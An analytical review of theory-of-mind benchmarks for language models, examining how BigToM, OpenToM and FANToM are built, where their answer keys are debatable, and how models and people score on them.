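BigToM starts from a causal template, an outline of how one thing leads to another in a person's mind. What someone perceives causes a belief, and the belief combines with a desire to cause an action. An event then changes the situation, and the person either perceives the change or doesn't. Gandhi and colleagues gave GPT-4 this outline with three examples and had it write a sentence for each part. This is one of the results, in shortened form:

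| Part of the template | Mei's story |
|---|---|
| Context | Mei dives for pearls off a Japanese village |
| Desire | She wants a pearl for her grandmother |
| First percept | She spots an oyster that looks old and big enough to hold one |
| First belief | She believes it contains a pearl |
| Event | An octopus opens the oyster, which is empty, and swims off |
| Percept of the event | She notices this, *or* she doesn't |
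| Action | She looks for another oyster, *or* she dives for this one |

A program then selects some of the sentences and adds a question. The table shows how each story ends and the correct answer.

| Question | False-belief version | True-belief control |
|---|---|---|
| Forward belief: does Mei believe the oyster has a pearl or is empty? | She doesn't notice the octopus: *pearl* | She notices it: *empty* |
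| Forward action: what will Mei do? | She doesn't notice the octopus: *dive for the oyster* | She notices it: *look for another* |
| Backward belief: does Mei believe the oyster has a pearl or is empty? | She dives for the oyster: *pearl* | She looks for another: *empty* |

Forward questions require reasoning from cause to effect. In backward questions, the story leaves out whether Mei noticed the octopus, and the reader must infer what she believes from what she does. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe the general method as inverse planning, which means assuming that people act sensibly given their beliefs and goals, then finding the belief that best explains the action.

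Suppose a reader thinks Mei noticed the octopus with probability *n*. If she still believes in the pearl she will certainly dive, and if she knows the oyster is empty she will dive anyway with probability *d*. Then

*P*(believes in the pearl | dives) = (1 − *n*) / (1 − *n* + *nd*)

With *n* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the answer "pearl" has a probability of 91%. If *d* is 0.8, perhaps because divers also collect shells, the probability drops to 56%. A backward question therefore has a clear answer only if the action would make little sense under the other belief.

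### What the design adds

Some shortcuts that work on earlier benchmarks fail here because the stories' content varies. A rule such as "name the first container" doesn't apply to a story about an oyster or a hiking trail. When Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the 200 stories, it listed 154 kinds of thing that change and 76 causes of change, including monkeys and power surges. The counts are rough because they depend on GPT-4's labels.

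The versions of a story differ by as little as one sentence, and Gandhi and colleagues count a false-belief answer as correct only if the model also gets the true-belief control right. In another kind of control, an irrelevant event replaces the important one. In Mei's story, a school of fish swims past and the oyster doesn't change.

Matched questions can also show where a model fails. If it correctly answers that Mei still believes the oyster contains a pearl but predicts that she will look for another oyster, it has failed to infer her action from her belief.

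The forward questions may still be easier than they look. A model could choose the original state whenever the story has a sentence with words like "does not notice", and the changed state otherwise. That rule would correctly answer every forward question in the table above, but it would fail on backward questions, which omit that sentence. Zhong and colleagues searched eight datasets for such rules, but BigToM was not among them.

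The forward questions also don't require a model to infer what Mei perceives, because the story always states it. GPT-4 had trouble with this inference in the transparent-container stories. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left it out because they regard errors there as failures of common sense about perception rather than of theory of mind. However those errors are classified, a high BigToM score doesn't show that a model can work out what someone sees.

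### How people and models did

Gandhi and colleagues had 200 people rate items from BigToM and other sources for clarity, coherence and lack of ambiguity. BigToM scored 0.26 points higher than stories written by researchers, which had average ratings from 3.8 for Ullman's alterations to 4.4 for Kosinski's tasks. It scored 1.15 points higher than SocialIQA, a large set of questions written by online workers. But the raters saw only forward-belief questions, the simplest of the three types, so their ratings don't cover the action and backward questions.

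Twenty other people answered the questions. Even they found backward belief hard, answering 82% of the true-belief questions and 72% of the false-belief questions correctly. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable uncertainty about whether the character had learned of the change.

The next table gives the models' scores when they saw no worked example and the story stated the character's first belief ("Mei believes...").

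| Model | Forward belief, true | Forward belief, false | Forward action, true | Forward action, false | Backward belief, true | Backward belief, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 43% | 72% | 76% | 52% | 35% | 73% |
| davinci-003 | 27% | 98% | 96% | 31% | 12% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35% | 95% | 97% | 22% | 10% | 92% |
| Claude 1.3 | 62% | 97% | 99% | 43% | 29% | 80% |
| Claude 2 | 55% | 94% | 96% | 49% | 30% | 82% |
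| GPT-4 | 91% | 99% | 98% | 92% | 62% | 77% |

The weaker models made opposite errors on the two kinds of forward question. On belief questions, they tended to repeat the belief stated in the story even after the character had seen the change. On action questions, they tended to predict a response to the change even when the character had missed it.

The models evidently answered some false-belief questions correctly by copying the first belief stated in the story. When the story didn't state that belief, GPT-3.5-turbo's score on false forward beliefs fell from 95% to 69%, while its score on true ones rose from 35% to 81%. The 69% is still far above its 19% on the matching action questions, so the gap between its belief and action scores seems real.

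GPT-4 did well on both kinds of forward question but struggled with the backward ones. On those, it scored 62% on one version of the stories and 77% on the other, but got both versions of the same story right only 40% of the time. The two versions have opposite answers, so these scores imply that it gave the same answer to both in about 59% of stories.

The human participants had seen an example question first. GPT-4 scored 40% without an example, 49% with one, and 65% when the example included written reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues caution against reading much into the 65% score, because a model can solve most of the questions by copying the example's pattern of reasoning.

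### Debatable answers

Gandhi and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their items contained commonsense errors. Later work suggests that many more are open to dispute. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from each of the six main conditions and had 510 people answer them. They kept only the questions with agreement above 90%, which left 249 of the 600.

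| Average agreement | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 94% | 69% | 79% |
| True belief | 78% | 90% | 68% |

Kim and colleagues say only that the rejected questions often had incoherent stories or debatable answer options. Two sample items in Gandhi and colleagues' paper illustrate what can go wrong.

In one story, Rashid is hiking to a summit when dense fog obscures the trail, but in the next sentence he does not notice the fog. The keyed answer is that he will hike on confidently, but a reader who finds it absurd to overlook thick fog might well choose the other option, that he will consider waiting. The template can lead to this problem because every story must have a version in which the character does not notice the event.

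In the other, Azola believes that a package on her doorstep contains a book she ordered. Wind blows it away, and a neighbour leaves a different package there with a scarf inside. Azola then retrieves the original package. The question is whether she believes the package contains the book or the scarf. The answer key lists the scarf as correct, presumably because going after the original implies that she knows about the swap. But the package she retrieved contains the book, so "the book" is at least as good an answer.

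However, the 351 rejected questions should not all be counted as errors. Each question had about 13 ratings on average, and with 13 raters, two dissenters bring agreement below 90%. If people answer 5% of questions wrongly for reasons unrelated to the question itself, this rule would reject about 14% of clear questions.

The filter makes the labels cleaner, but it also changes what the test covers and may narrow it. The surviving questions probably come more from conditions with high agreement, such as false forward belief, and less from backward belief, the hardest inference. Kim and colleagues don't report how many questions survived from each condition.

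They report scores only for the questions they kept, so their results don't show how much the filter raised any model's score.

Some disagreement is probably unavoidable in realistic stories, because characters can draw conclusions from everyday clues. *MuSeToM* (2026), a benchmark about how sensory cues change beliefs, includes a case adapted from a BigToM story about a pitcher of oat milk. In the adapted version, a label gives the character a reason to suspect that the pitcher contains almond milk. A reader could conclude that she should change her mind, but in the final answer key she still believes it is oat milk, because the label isn't enough to establish what is in the pitcher. *MuSeToM* added the label, so this isn't an error in BigToM, but the case shows that the "correct" belief can depend heavily on how much evidence a reader thinks a person needs.

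### Questions about a missing event

In *Jev-ToM*, a comparison of models on nine benchmarks, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) found a clearer fault. They dropped 50 of their initial 1,250 BigToM questions because the answer marked correct depends on an event that the story leaves out.

All 50 are "percept-to-belief" questions, which give only the first part of a story and ask what the character believes at that point. The sample covers 50 groups of related questions, and 50 stories with 25 versions each would make exactly 1,250, so the fault seems to affect this question type in every story in the sample.

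In Mei's story, for example, the shortened version would end when she spots a promising oyster, and the question would be whether she believes it has a pearl or is empty. A reader would choose the pearl. The true-belief answer in the full template is "empty", but that makes sense only if Mei has seen the octopus, which hasn't appeared in the shortened version. A program that attached the full story's answer to the shortened story would produce this kind of error.

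The error probably didn't affect the original results. Gandhi and colleagues report accuracies of 92% or higher on this question type, which would be very unlikely if the answer key had been wrong. The error may have arisen in the released files or in a later conversion of them.

A milder version of the problem appears in one of Gandhi and colleagues' own controls. Naveen, a baker, sees that his oven is hot, listens to a street musician and starts baking. The question is whether he believes the oven is at the right temperature or has cooled because of "the power outage". There is no outage in the story, so although the answer key is right, the wording could lead a careful reader to think there was one.

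### GPT-4 as author and test taker

GPT-4 wrote BigToM and also got the best scores on it, so the result could be circular. The stories might be easy for GPT-4 because they use its own phrasing, or because it wrote only stories that it could solve.

Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing a story and answering a question about it are different tasks. A model writing the story sees the whole template, while a model taking the test must infer a part that the program has removed. GPT-4's trouble with backward questions supports this, since it couldn't reliably infer characters' beliefs from actions it had written itself.

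The reply is weakest for questions about forward actions. For these, GPT-4 wrote both the story and the two possible actions, and Gandhi and colleagues assumed that it was good at predicting what people would do. The correct answer is in effect GPT-4's own prediction. They observe that GPT-4 matched or slightly exceeded people in this condition, but a model could exceed people simply by reproducing its own predictions. Kim and colleagues' raters had some of their lowest agreement on the false-belief version of these questions.

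For a direct test, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 2 fill in 30 templates, which made 750 further questions.

| Test taker | Questions written by Claude 2 | Questions written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 67.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4 | 85.8% | 86.1% |

Claude 2 did slightly worse in the first column, where it would have done relatively better if models had an advantage on their own stories. The statistical test also showed no sign that a model's score depended on who wrote the questions (*p* = 0.62). This is good evidence against a large advantage, but with only 30 stories, an advantage of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

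The experiment can't rule out an advantage that all language models share. Models wrote both sets of stories from the same template, so both sets may be in a style that is easier for models than people's writing. Having people fill in the template would test this.

Having a language model write the questions also limits how hard they can be. Gandhi and colleagues first tried davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, but both made frequent common-sense errors, even when told to check and revise their work. A model that misunderstands some kind of social situation is likely to write poor questions about it, and good questions about that situation are the ones that would best expose the model's weakness.

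### Scores near the ceiling

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored 98.0% in early 2025 on the 249 questions that Kim and colleagues kept. The lowest score without special prompting was 93.6%. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left BigToM out of their experiments in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* because earlier work had found it close to saturated, meaning that scores were too near the maximum to show where models fail.

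Each of the 249 questions is worth 0.4 percentage points. GPT-4o missed five of them and the best version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 missed two, so chance could easily account for the difference. GPT-4o's score has a 95% confidence interval of about 95.4% to 99.1%.

The unfiltered questions may have a lower ceiling, so scores on them could look less saturated than they are. In Chung and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, scored 85.1%, slightly below the 86.9% of a GPT-3.5 model from 2023. Half of the 1,200 questions were easy controls. If Luna got 98% of those right, it got about 72% of the others. Average agreement among Kim and colleagues' raters was about 80% across the same six conditions, so a model that answered like a typical person might not do much better. A score of 85% on this version of BigToM and 98% on the other could therefore reflect the same ability.

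A low score on the filtered questions is still informative, because people find the questions clear. When Kim and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to reason step by step, it gave about 59 more wrong answers, and its score fell from 98.0% to 74.3%. They don't explain the drop. The reasoning may have led Gemini away from correct answers, or Gemini may have given correct answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise.

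Breaking down the few remaining errors by condition would also help. If a model's mistakes were all on true-belief questions, it might still be repeating the belief stated in the story, which is how GPT-3.5-turbo went wrong. Mistakes spread evenly across conditions would suggest occasional slips or faulty questions.

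## OpenToM and questions about attitudes

In the Sally-Anne story, Anne moves the marble for no stated reason. *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses stories whose characters have tastes, personalities and motives. Stories about moved objects usually leave feelings out, but *OpenToM* includes questions about how one character would feel about what another did. No physical fact settles how someone would feel, so the correct answer depends on the judgement of the people who labelled the data.

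### Characters with motives

Each story has a "mover", who moves an object, and an "observer", who may or may not see it happen. A program takes the setting from ToMi, then decides, largely at random, whether each character likes the object and what each believes, perhaps wrongly, about the other's taste. The mover also gets one of three personalities. A considerate mover acts for the observer's comfort, an inconsiderate mover acts for their own, and a "negativistic" mover wants to make the observer uncomfortable.

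GPT-3.5 Turbo uses these details to generate three actions the mover might take, with a reason for each, and then selects one, such as the most considerate or the most selfish. The program puts the result into an outline that always specifies whether the observer saw the move, because ToMi can leave this unclear. GPT-3.5 Turbo then expands the outline into a story of about 200 words, with instructions not to describe the observer's attitude.

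The researchers checked every story and revised 17.8% of the drafts to remove wording that gave away answers, such as "gratitude" or "upset". The resulting 596 stories are on average more than four times as long as ToMi's. GPT-4 Turbo wrote another 100 stories that are even longer.

A simplified example shows the kinds of question. Sam loves rubber ducks, but Amy thinks he hates them. Both see a rubber duck in a bucket. Amy, who is considerate, wants to keep it away from Sam, so she puts it in her backpack. Sam sees her do this, but she doesn't notice him watching.

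| Kind of question | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse location | Does Sam think the duck is still where it was at first? | No |
| Fine location | Where exactly does Sam think it is? | Amy's backpack |
| Multi-hop | How does Sam think its accessibility has changed? | Less accessible |
| Attitude | How would Sam feel about Amy's action if he saw it? | Negative |

Multi-hop questions take several steps of reasoning. Here the model must work out that Sam knows where the duck is, and that people don't normally take things from someone else's backpack. Other multi-hop questions are about whether a container has become fuller. All the question types except attitude also have second-order versions, which are about what one character thinks another believes. For example, Amy thinks that Sam thinks the duck is still in the bucket.

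The model must answer the attitude question on the assumption that Sam saw the move. The question is difficult because the reader knows Amy meant well, but Sam doesn't know this and only sees her take something he loves. A model that answers "positive" because of her kind intention has judged the event from its own point of view instead of Sam's. The question therefore meets Quesque and Rossetti's non-merging condition.

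Xu and colleagues define the correct attitude as

*att** = argmax *P*(*att* | do(*act*), *P*ₒ)

Here *act* is the mover's action, *P*ₒ is the observer's preference, and "argmax" selects the most probable attitude. The notation do(*act*), which comes from the study of causation, means taking the action as given and ignoring what led to it, including Amy's personality and intention.

### Results by question type

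Xu and colleagues report macro-averaged F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each possible answer, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. The macro average counts every answer equally, so a model that never gives a rare answer scores much lower.

| Question type | Annotator agreement | Random guessing | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | Llama 2 13B, trained on OpenToM |
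|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse location, first-order | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coarse location, second-order | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Fine location, first-order | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Fine location, second-order | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Multi-hop, first-order | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Multi-hop, second-order | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
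| Attitude | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

OpenToM concludes that models do well on some beliefs about the physical world but poorly on psychological states. Consistent with this, step-by-step reasoning greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's coarse-location scores but barely changed its attitude score.

The fine-location scores don't fit this pattern, because these are physical questions and GPT-4 Turbo did worst on them. Part of the reason may be that a location can be described in more than one way. A story can place the same object in a living room and in a backpack, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes answers hard to score. Some stories also leave it unclear how much the observer saw. In one, Mary takes slippers from an attic drawer to a coffee table downstairs while Hazel watches from the attic doorway. Hazel knows the slippers have left the drawer, but she may not see where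 they end up.

The first-order averages also combine scores that differ widely between the two characters. The mover always knows where the object went, so questions about the mover resemble true-belief controls. On first-order coarse location questions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.46 higher for the mover than for the observer.

### Labels that rest on judgement

Graduate students at a British university labelled the coarse-location, accessibility and attitude questions. They had no instructions beyond the story and the question. A program worked out the remaining answers from their labels and the stored plot.

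Xu and colleagues had three annotators independently answer five questions about each of 100 stories. Average agreement between pairs of annotators was 87.0% on attitude questions and 99.3% on location questions. The paper's "human performance" figures are these agreement rates, not scores from a separate group of people who took the test.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the questions involve "minimal subjectivity". This is reasonable for the location questions but too strong for the attitude questions. When one of three annotators dissents, only one of the three pairs agrees, so average agreement of 87% means that the annotators disagreed on between 13% and 20% of the attitude questions.

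One of the published stories shows how this can happen. Genesis and Felix both love watermelon and are overjoyed to find one in the pantry. Felix then leaves, "seemingly disinterested", and Genesis moves the watermelon to the kitchen counter, where both can easily reach it. If Felix had seen this, he might have been pleased because he loves watermelon, or he might not have cared because he seemed to have lost interest and the watermelon had only moved to the counter. Both answers are defensible, so a model could be marked wrong for a reasonable reading of Felix.

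Such cases can't explain most of GPT-4 Turbo's errors. If the key held one annotator's answers, a second annotator would match it about 87% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo's F1 of 0.54 is far below that. These cases matter more for better models. Zhong and colleagues raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on attitude questions from 36% to 76% by training it on OpenToM with reinforcement learning and written reasoning. About half of the remaining 24 points could be disagreement between people. Some of the gain may come from learning how these particular annotators judge.

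Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the labels are right. The annotators all studied computer science, and Xu and colleagues warn that their similar backgrounds may bias the labels. People with other backgrounds might agree with each other just as well on different answers.

Attitude questions make up only 4% of the benchmark, but multi-hop questions, which make up just over half, also need judgement. For example, whether an object in a friend's backpack is "less accessible" depends on a social norm and perhaps on the particular friend. Two annotators gave the same answer to first-order multi-hop questions 87.3% of the time, almost the same rate as for attitude questions.

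### Personality as a cue

If considerate movers usually pleased the observer, a model could answer attitude questions from the description of the mover's personality. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving some movers false beliefs about the observer's taste. Amy upsets Sam because she is wrong about what he likes, and a spiteful mover who makes the same mistake may please the observer by accident. If movers are right only half the time, personality should predict very little about the observer's attitude. But Xu and colleagues don't report how often each personality goes with each attitude in the finished stories, so personality may still partly predict attitude.

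GPT-4 Turbo seems to have relied on the mover's personality anyway. It correctly identified 95% of the negative attitudes, but only 26% of the positive and 19% of the neutral ones. The mover was always inconsiderate or negativistic when the model mistook a positive attitude for a negative one, and always considerate when it mistook a neutral attitude for a positive one. The evidence is weaker for neutral attitudes that it called negative. The mover was inconsiderate or negativistic in 80% of those cases, but would be in 67% by chance if all three personalities are equally common.

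It is sometimes right to take personality into account. Xu and colleagues treat it as hidden from the observer, but many of their characters are friends or flatmates, who would normally know whether the other is considerate. Sam might reasonably think Amy must have had a good reason. A model that answered "neutral" on these grounds would be reasoning about what Sam knows, but its answer would be scored as wrong.

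The trained Llama 2 model's results are some evidence that the attitude questions can't be answered from an easy cue. A model usually learns any simple regularity in the labels during training, and Xu and colleagues repeated the attitude questions many times in the training data. The model still reached only 0.55 on them, compared with 0.98 on first-order coarse location. But inconsistent labels are also hard to learn, so they could produce the same result.

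### What the 2026 audit found

Zhong and colleagues searched for shortcuts and found them in ToMi and Hi-ToM but not in OpenToM, which counts in OpenToM's favour. However, the search could have missed a shortcut that works only for attitude questions. A rule that answered all of those correctly and guessed on the rest would beat guessing by only 17 points overall, even if attitude questions made up a quarter of the sample. That is short of the 20-point threshold, so the search would have missed the rule unless Zhong and colleagues applied the threshold to each question type separately.

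Their counterfactual rewrites, in which GPT-5 changed a few words to flip the correct answer, can reveal reliance on a shortcut that nobody has thought of. For example, if "loves" became "hates" in Sam's story, he should welcome the duck's removal. Amy's personality and action would stay the same, so a model that relied on her personality would give the same answer to both versions and get at most one right. Its accuracy on the original stories might not reveal this.

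Zhong and colleagues' measure, conditional flip consistency, is the share of stories the model originally got right that it also gets right after the change. They report only its lower limit, (*a* + *b* − 1) / *a*, where *a* is the model's accuracy on the originals and *b* is its accuracy on the rewrites. Consistency is at this limit if all the model's errors on the rewrites, a share of 1 − *b*, fall on stories it originally got right, because it then gets both versions right in only *a* − (1 − *b*) of cases. If the formula gives a negative number, the lower limit is zero. The same accuracies also give an upper limit of *b*/*a*, or 100% if *b* is larger than *a*.

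| Seven-billion-parameter model | Original stories | Rewritten stories | Lowest possible consistency | Highest possible consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 46.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Supervised training | 83.1% | 66.0% | 59.1% | 79.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 79.0% | 91.1% |

The untrained model's accuracy hardly changed, but this doesn't establish robustness, because the same scores could arise if it got the second version right every time it got the first right, or never. The corresponding ranges for the two trained models barely overlap, so the one trained to reason very probably responded to the decisive words more reliably. Zhong and colleagues had both versions of each story, so they could have calculated exact figures by counting the pairs.

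They also tried the opposite change, moving the stories to a hospital, a museum and an airport while keeping the underlying logic. The supervised model's accuracy fell from 83% to 76%, while the reasoning model's fell only from 89% to 88%. The supervised model apparently relied more than the reasoning model on irrelevant details and less on relevant ones.

The rewrites also have label problems. Zhong and colleagues inspected the reasoning model's remaining errors and attributed most of them to edits that left the correct answer ambiguous. Questions about attitudes seem especially prone to this, because someone who stops liking an object may become indifferent to losing it rather than glad. The published results don't report attitude questions separately, so it is unclear whether the model improved on them.

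A model could also pass with a rule that uses the decisive word, such as "negative if the observer likes the object and someone takes it away". This rule is as hard to classify as the last-seen rule for Sally-Anne.

### Wider coverage and less certain answers

Scores on OpenToM are still low. The 12 models in Chung and colleagues' comparison scored between 34.0% and 61.8%. The highest score came from a GPT-3.5 model from 2023, four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna. Another model, Jev, gives a probability with each answer. Of the OpenToM answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 90%, 29% were wrong according to the key. The figure was below 10% on seven of the other eight benchmarks. Jev may be overconfident about these stories, or a careful reader might reject some of the labels. There are probably too few attitude questions to account for most of these errors, so the location and multi-hop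 labels need checking as well.

Readers can often settle a dispute about a ToMi label by checking who was in the room, but rereading the story won't settle whether Felix would be pleased or indifferent. Xu and colleagues reduced disputes about attitudes by making the mover's action clash as sharply as possible with the observer's taste, but this limits the questions to simple reactions to a single event. Questions about mixed feelings, or about resentment that builds over months, would cover more of theory of mind but leave even more room for disagreement. For such questions, it may be better to keep every annotator's answer and give a model credit for any answer that a substantial minority chose.

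## FANToM and the difference between losing track of events and misjudging beliefs

OpenToM's most debatable labels concern how someone would feel. FANToM, a conversation benchmark by Kim and colleagues, tests whether a model can track who knows what. People join and leave the conversations, and the reader has to notice what each of them missed, whereas a storyteller can give away much of the answer by writing "Carlos did not see this".

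Models still make many mistakes on FANToM, unlike on ToMi's false-belief questions. A model might answer wrongly because it lost track of who was present, or because it misjudged what those people believe despite tracking who was present correctly. Only the second mistake is clearly a failure of theory of mind.

### How the conversations and questions work

FANToM has 256 conversations, which the GPT-3.5 model davinci-003 wrote as small talk between people who have just met. From time to time a program picks someone to leave, for one of 64 reasons such as an expiring parking meter, and the others keep talking. GPT-4 then summarises what the absent person missed and writes questions that the summary answers. GPT-4 also answers each question twice, once from the part of the conversation the person missed and once from the part they heard.

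In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee while Linda tells David and Sally about her dog.

| Question type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | What breed is Linda's dog? | Golden retriever |
| Belief, free response or two options | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the fact question? | Linda, David, Sally |
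| Answerability, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer? | Yes |
| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access, yes/no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

The fact question is a control. The other questions fall into six types, counting the two forms of the belief question separately, and their answers all depend on who heard about the golden retriever. Answerability questions require an extra step because the model has to find the breed itself.

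### Tempting wrong answers

FANToM's belief questions offer two options, and in the wrong one, the character believes a fact they missed in the conversation. For example, "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever" repeats more words from the conversation than the correct option does. A model that picks whichever option best matches the text will therefore score below the 50% expected from guessing. Several models did, including davinci-003 at 17.7% and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 39.0%.

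This design defeats one shortcut but may open another. The correct option always comes from the part of the conversation that the person heard, so a model could learn to prefer the option with *less* overlap, or any option that says the person doesn't know. Kim and colleagues trained Flan-T5-XL, a fairly small Google model, on some of FANToM's topics and tested it on others. It got 93.4% of the two-option questions right, about as many as people did, but only 75% to 79% of the lists. A rule of this kind would produce such a gap, although they didn't test for one. (The word-based rules that Zhong and colleagues found for FANToM apply to other question types.)

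Some correct options do attribute a definite belief. In one conversation, Anna says she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. Gina then comes back and hears Anna say that upbeat songs get her going. The question is how Gina thinks Anna motivated herself, and the correct option is the songs, which is clearly the better of the two. But in the free-response version, "Gina doesn't know" would also be a sensible answer, and the scoring program only checks whether a response is closer in meaning to the songs or to the reminders.

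Online workers checked the answers to the two-option questions. Kim and colleagues removed the question sets that the workers marked as wrong, about 8.6% of the total. They report no separate check of the lists.

### All-correct scoring

FANToM's main score, similar to ToMi's joint accuracy, gives credit for a set of questions about one fact only if the model answers them all correctly. The usual version, "All", leaves out the free-response question. Kim and colleagues use this scoring to detect what they call illusory theory of mind, in which a model answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning.

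As with joint accuracy on Hi-ToM, the score falls quickly as the number of questions grows. With independent errors and a probability *p* of answering each question correctly, the probability of getting all *k* right is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ᵏ

| Accuracy per question | All of 3 correct | All of 12 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 7% |
| 90% | 73% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 54% |
| 99% | 97% | 89% |

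The two columns roughly match the number of questions people and models answered. FANToM averages about two two-option belief questions, two list questions and nearly eight yes/no questions per fact, about 12 in all. People answered only one belief question and the two list questions, because Kim and colleagues considered the yes/no questions redundant for them. If errors are independent, a score of 87.5% requires getting 95.6% of answers right with three questions and 98.9% with 12.

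Errors are rarely independent. If they fall in the same sets of questions, the all-correct score can be much higher than the formula gives, but never higher than the accuracy on the hardest question type.

| Test taker | Belief, two options | Answerability, list | Information access, list | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 73.3% | 37.8% | 36.4% | 12.3% |
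| GPT-4, June, step by step | 80.6% | 51.1% | 63.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4, October, step by step | 74.7% | 40.4% | 46.4% | 14.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on FANToM | 93.4% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 53.7% |

The human figures come from 11 computer science students who answered 32 sets between them. They answered every question correctly in 28 sets, for an all-correct score of 87.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 95%. Their eight wrong answers fell in the other four sets. One would expect this clustering if students who misunderstood a conversation answered all the questions about it accordingly, but also if the four sets themselves were faulty.

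The unequal number of questions explains only part of the gap between people and models. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 could not have scored above 51.1% on the three question types the students answered, because it got only that share of the answerability lists right.

The scores may also be imprecise. In the two step-by-step rows for GPT-4, the all-correct score fell from 26.6% to 14.8% between tests four months apart, even though both tests used the same named version of the model.

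### What goes wrong in the answers

Nesting doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. The October GPT-4 got 63.0% of second-order belief questions right and only 49.1% of first-order ones. Length does matter, since the June version's step-by-step score fell from 26.6% to 15.4% when it had to read a whole conversation instead of the relevant excerpt. Searching a long text for the relevant part is an auxiliary demand.

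When asked to list who knew a fact, models more often included people who didn't know it than left out people who did. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the first error, but for most models it increased the second. This suggests that the first error fell partly because models became more reluctant to say that anyone knew the fact, and not just because they got better at telling who did.

Both errors persist in newer models. The LessWrong forum post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes an informal rerun on 174 question sets, with a language model grading the answers. GPT-5.5 had an all-correct score of 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. In one conversation, Claude answered as if Nathaniel knew about a volunteering trip that Josue had described before Nathaniel joined. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake in another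 conversation. Cash had heard the relevant exchange, but GPT-5.5 required an explicit sign that he had taken it in.

If the rerun kept about 12 questions per set and errors were independent, an accuracy of 96.8% per question would be enough to produce GPT-5.5's score. That is slightly higher than the 95.6% behind the students' higher score. So the all-correct scores alone don't show that GPT-5.5 is worse than people. The post's separate results for answerability and information access are better evidence, because models still scored clearly below humans on both.

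Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In one conversation, Collin explains a family tradition while Elena is present, and Elena leaves. Nina then enters, says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. The correct answer according to the key is no, because Nina wasn't there for the explanation. A model answered yes, because Collin seems to have mistaken her for Elena, who was. The post's author thinks the model's answer is defensible, and it arguably takes more account of what Collin believes than the key does. Under all-correct scoring, a model that misses a single question because of a label like this fails the whole set.

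### Giving the model a record of events

Yi and colleagues designed a method for finding out where models go wrong. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language for describing what an action requires and what it changes. The steps are as follows:

1. A language model reads the story and lists the people, objects and places in it, with their starting positions.
2. The model rewrites the events as formal actions, such as "Karen opens the microwave".
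3. A program checks that each action is possible, skips it if not, and updates a record of where everything is and what each person has seen and heard.
4. The model answers the question with this record in front of it.

Karen can open the microwave only if she is in the kitchen with it. After she opens it, the record includes that she has seen the bag of chips inside. In a conversation, everyone present hears what is said, and the record lists what each person has heard.

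Yi and colleagues tested the method on FANToM and on two benchmarks with questions about people's beliefs and goals as they move around a home, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. They also tested two ablations, versions that each lacked one part of the method. In one, the model wrote its own rules for what actions require and change. In the other, it got the list of formal actions but no computed record.

| GPT-4o's method | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
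|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Method without ready-made rules | 74.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| Formal actions, no computed record | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| Full method | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% | 91.7% |

A second table in the paper lists 78.5% for the full method on FANToM. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2, an open model, improved by similar amounts on that benchmark, from 41% to 79% and from 46% to 80% respectively.

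Yi and colleagues describe the human score of 87.5% on FANToM as an average per question, but in Kim and colleagues' results it is the all-correct score. The students averaged 91.7% over the three question types, so GPT-4o was still about 12 points behind people, rather than the seven or eight points calculated from 87.5%.

Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because their parsing and state tracking are unreliable, and much less because of limits in belief reasoning. Parsing, which here means turning the text into a list of events, accounts for more of the gain than state tracking does. On FANToM, the list of formal actions alone brought 29 of the 35 points. The computed record added only about five, compared with 11 on MMToM-QA and nine on MuMA-ToM.

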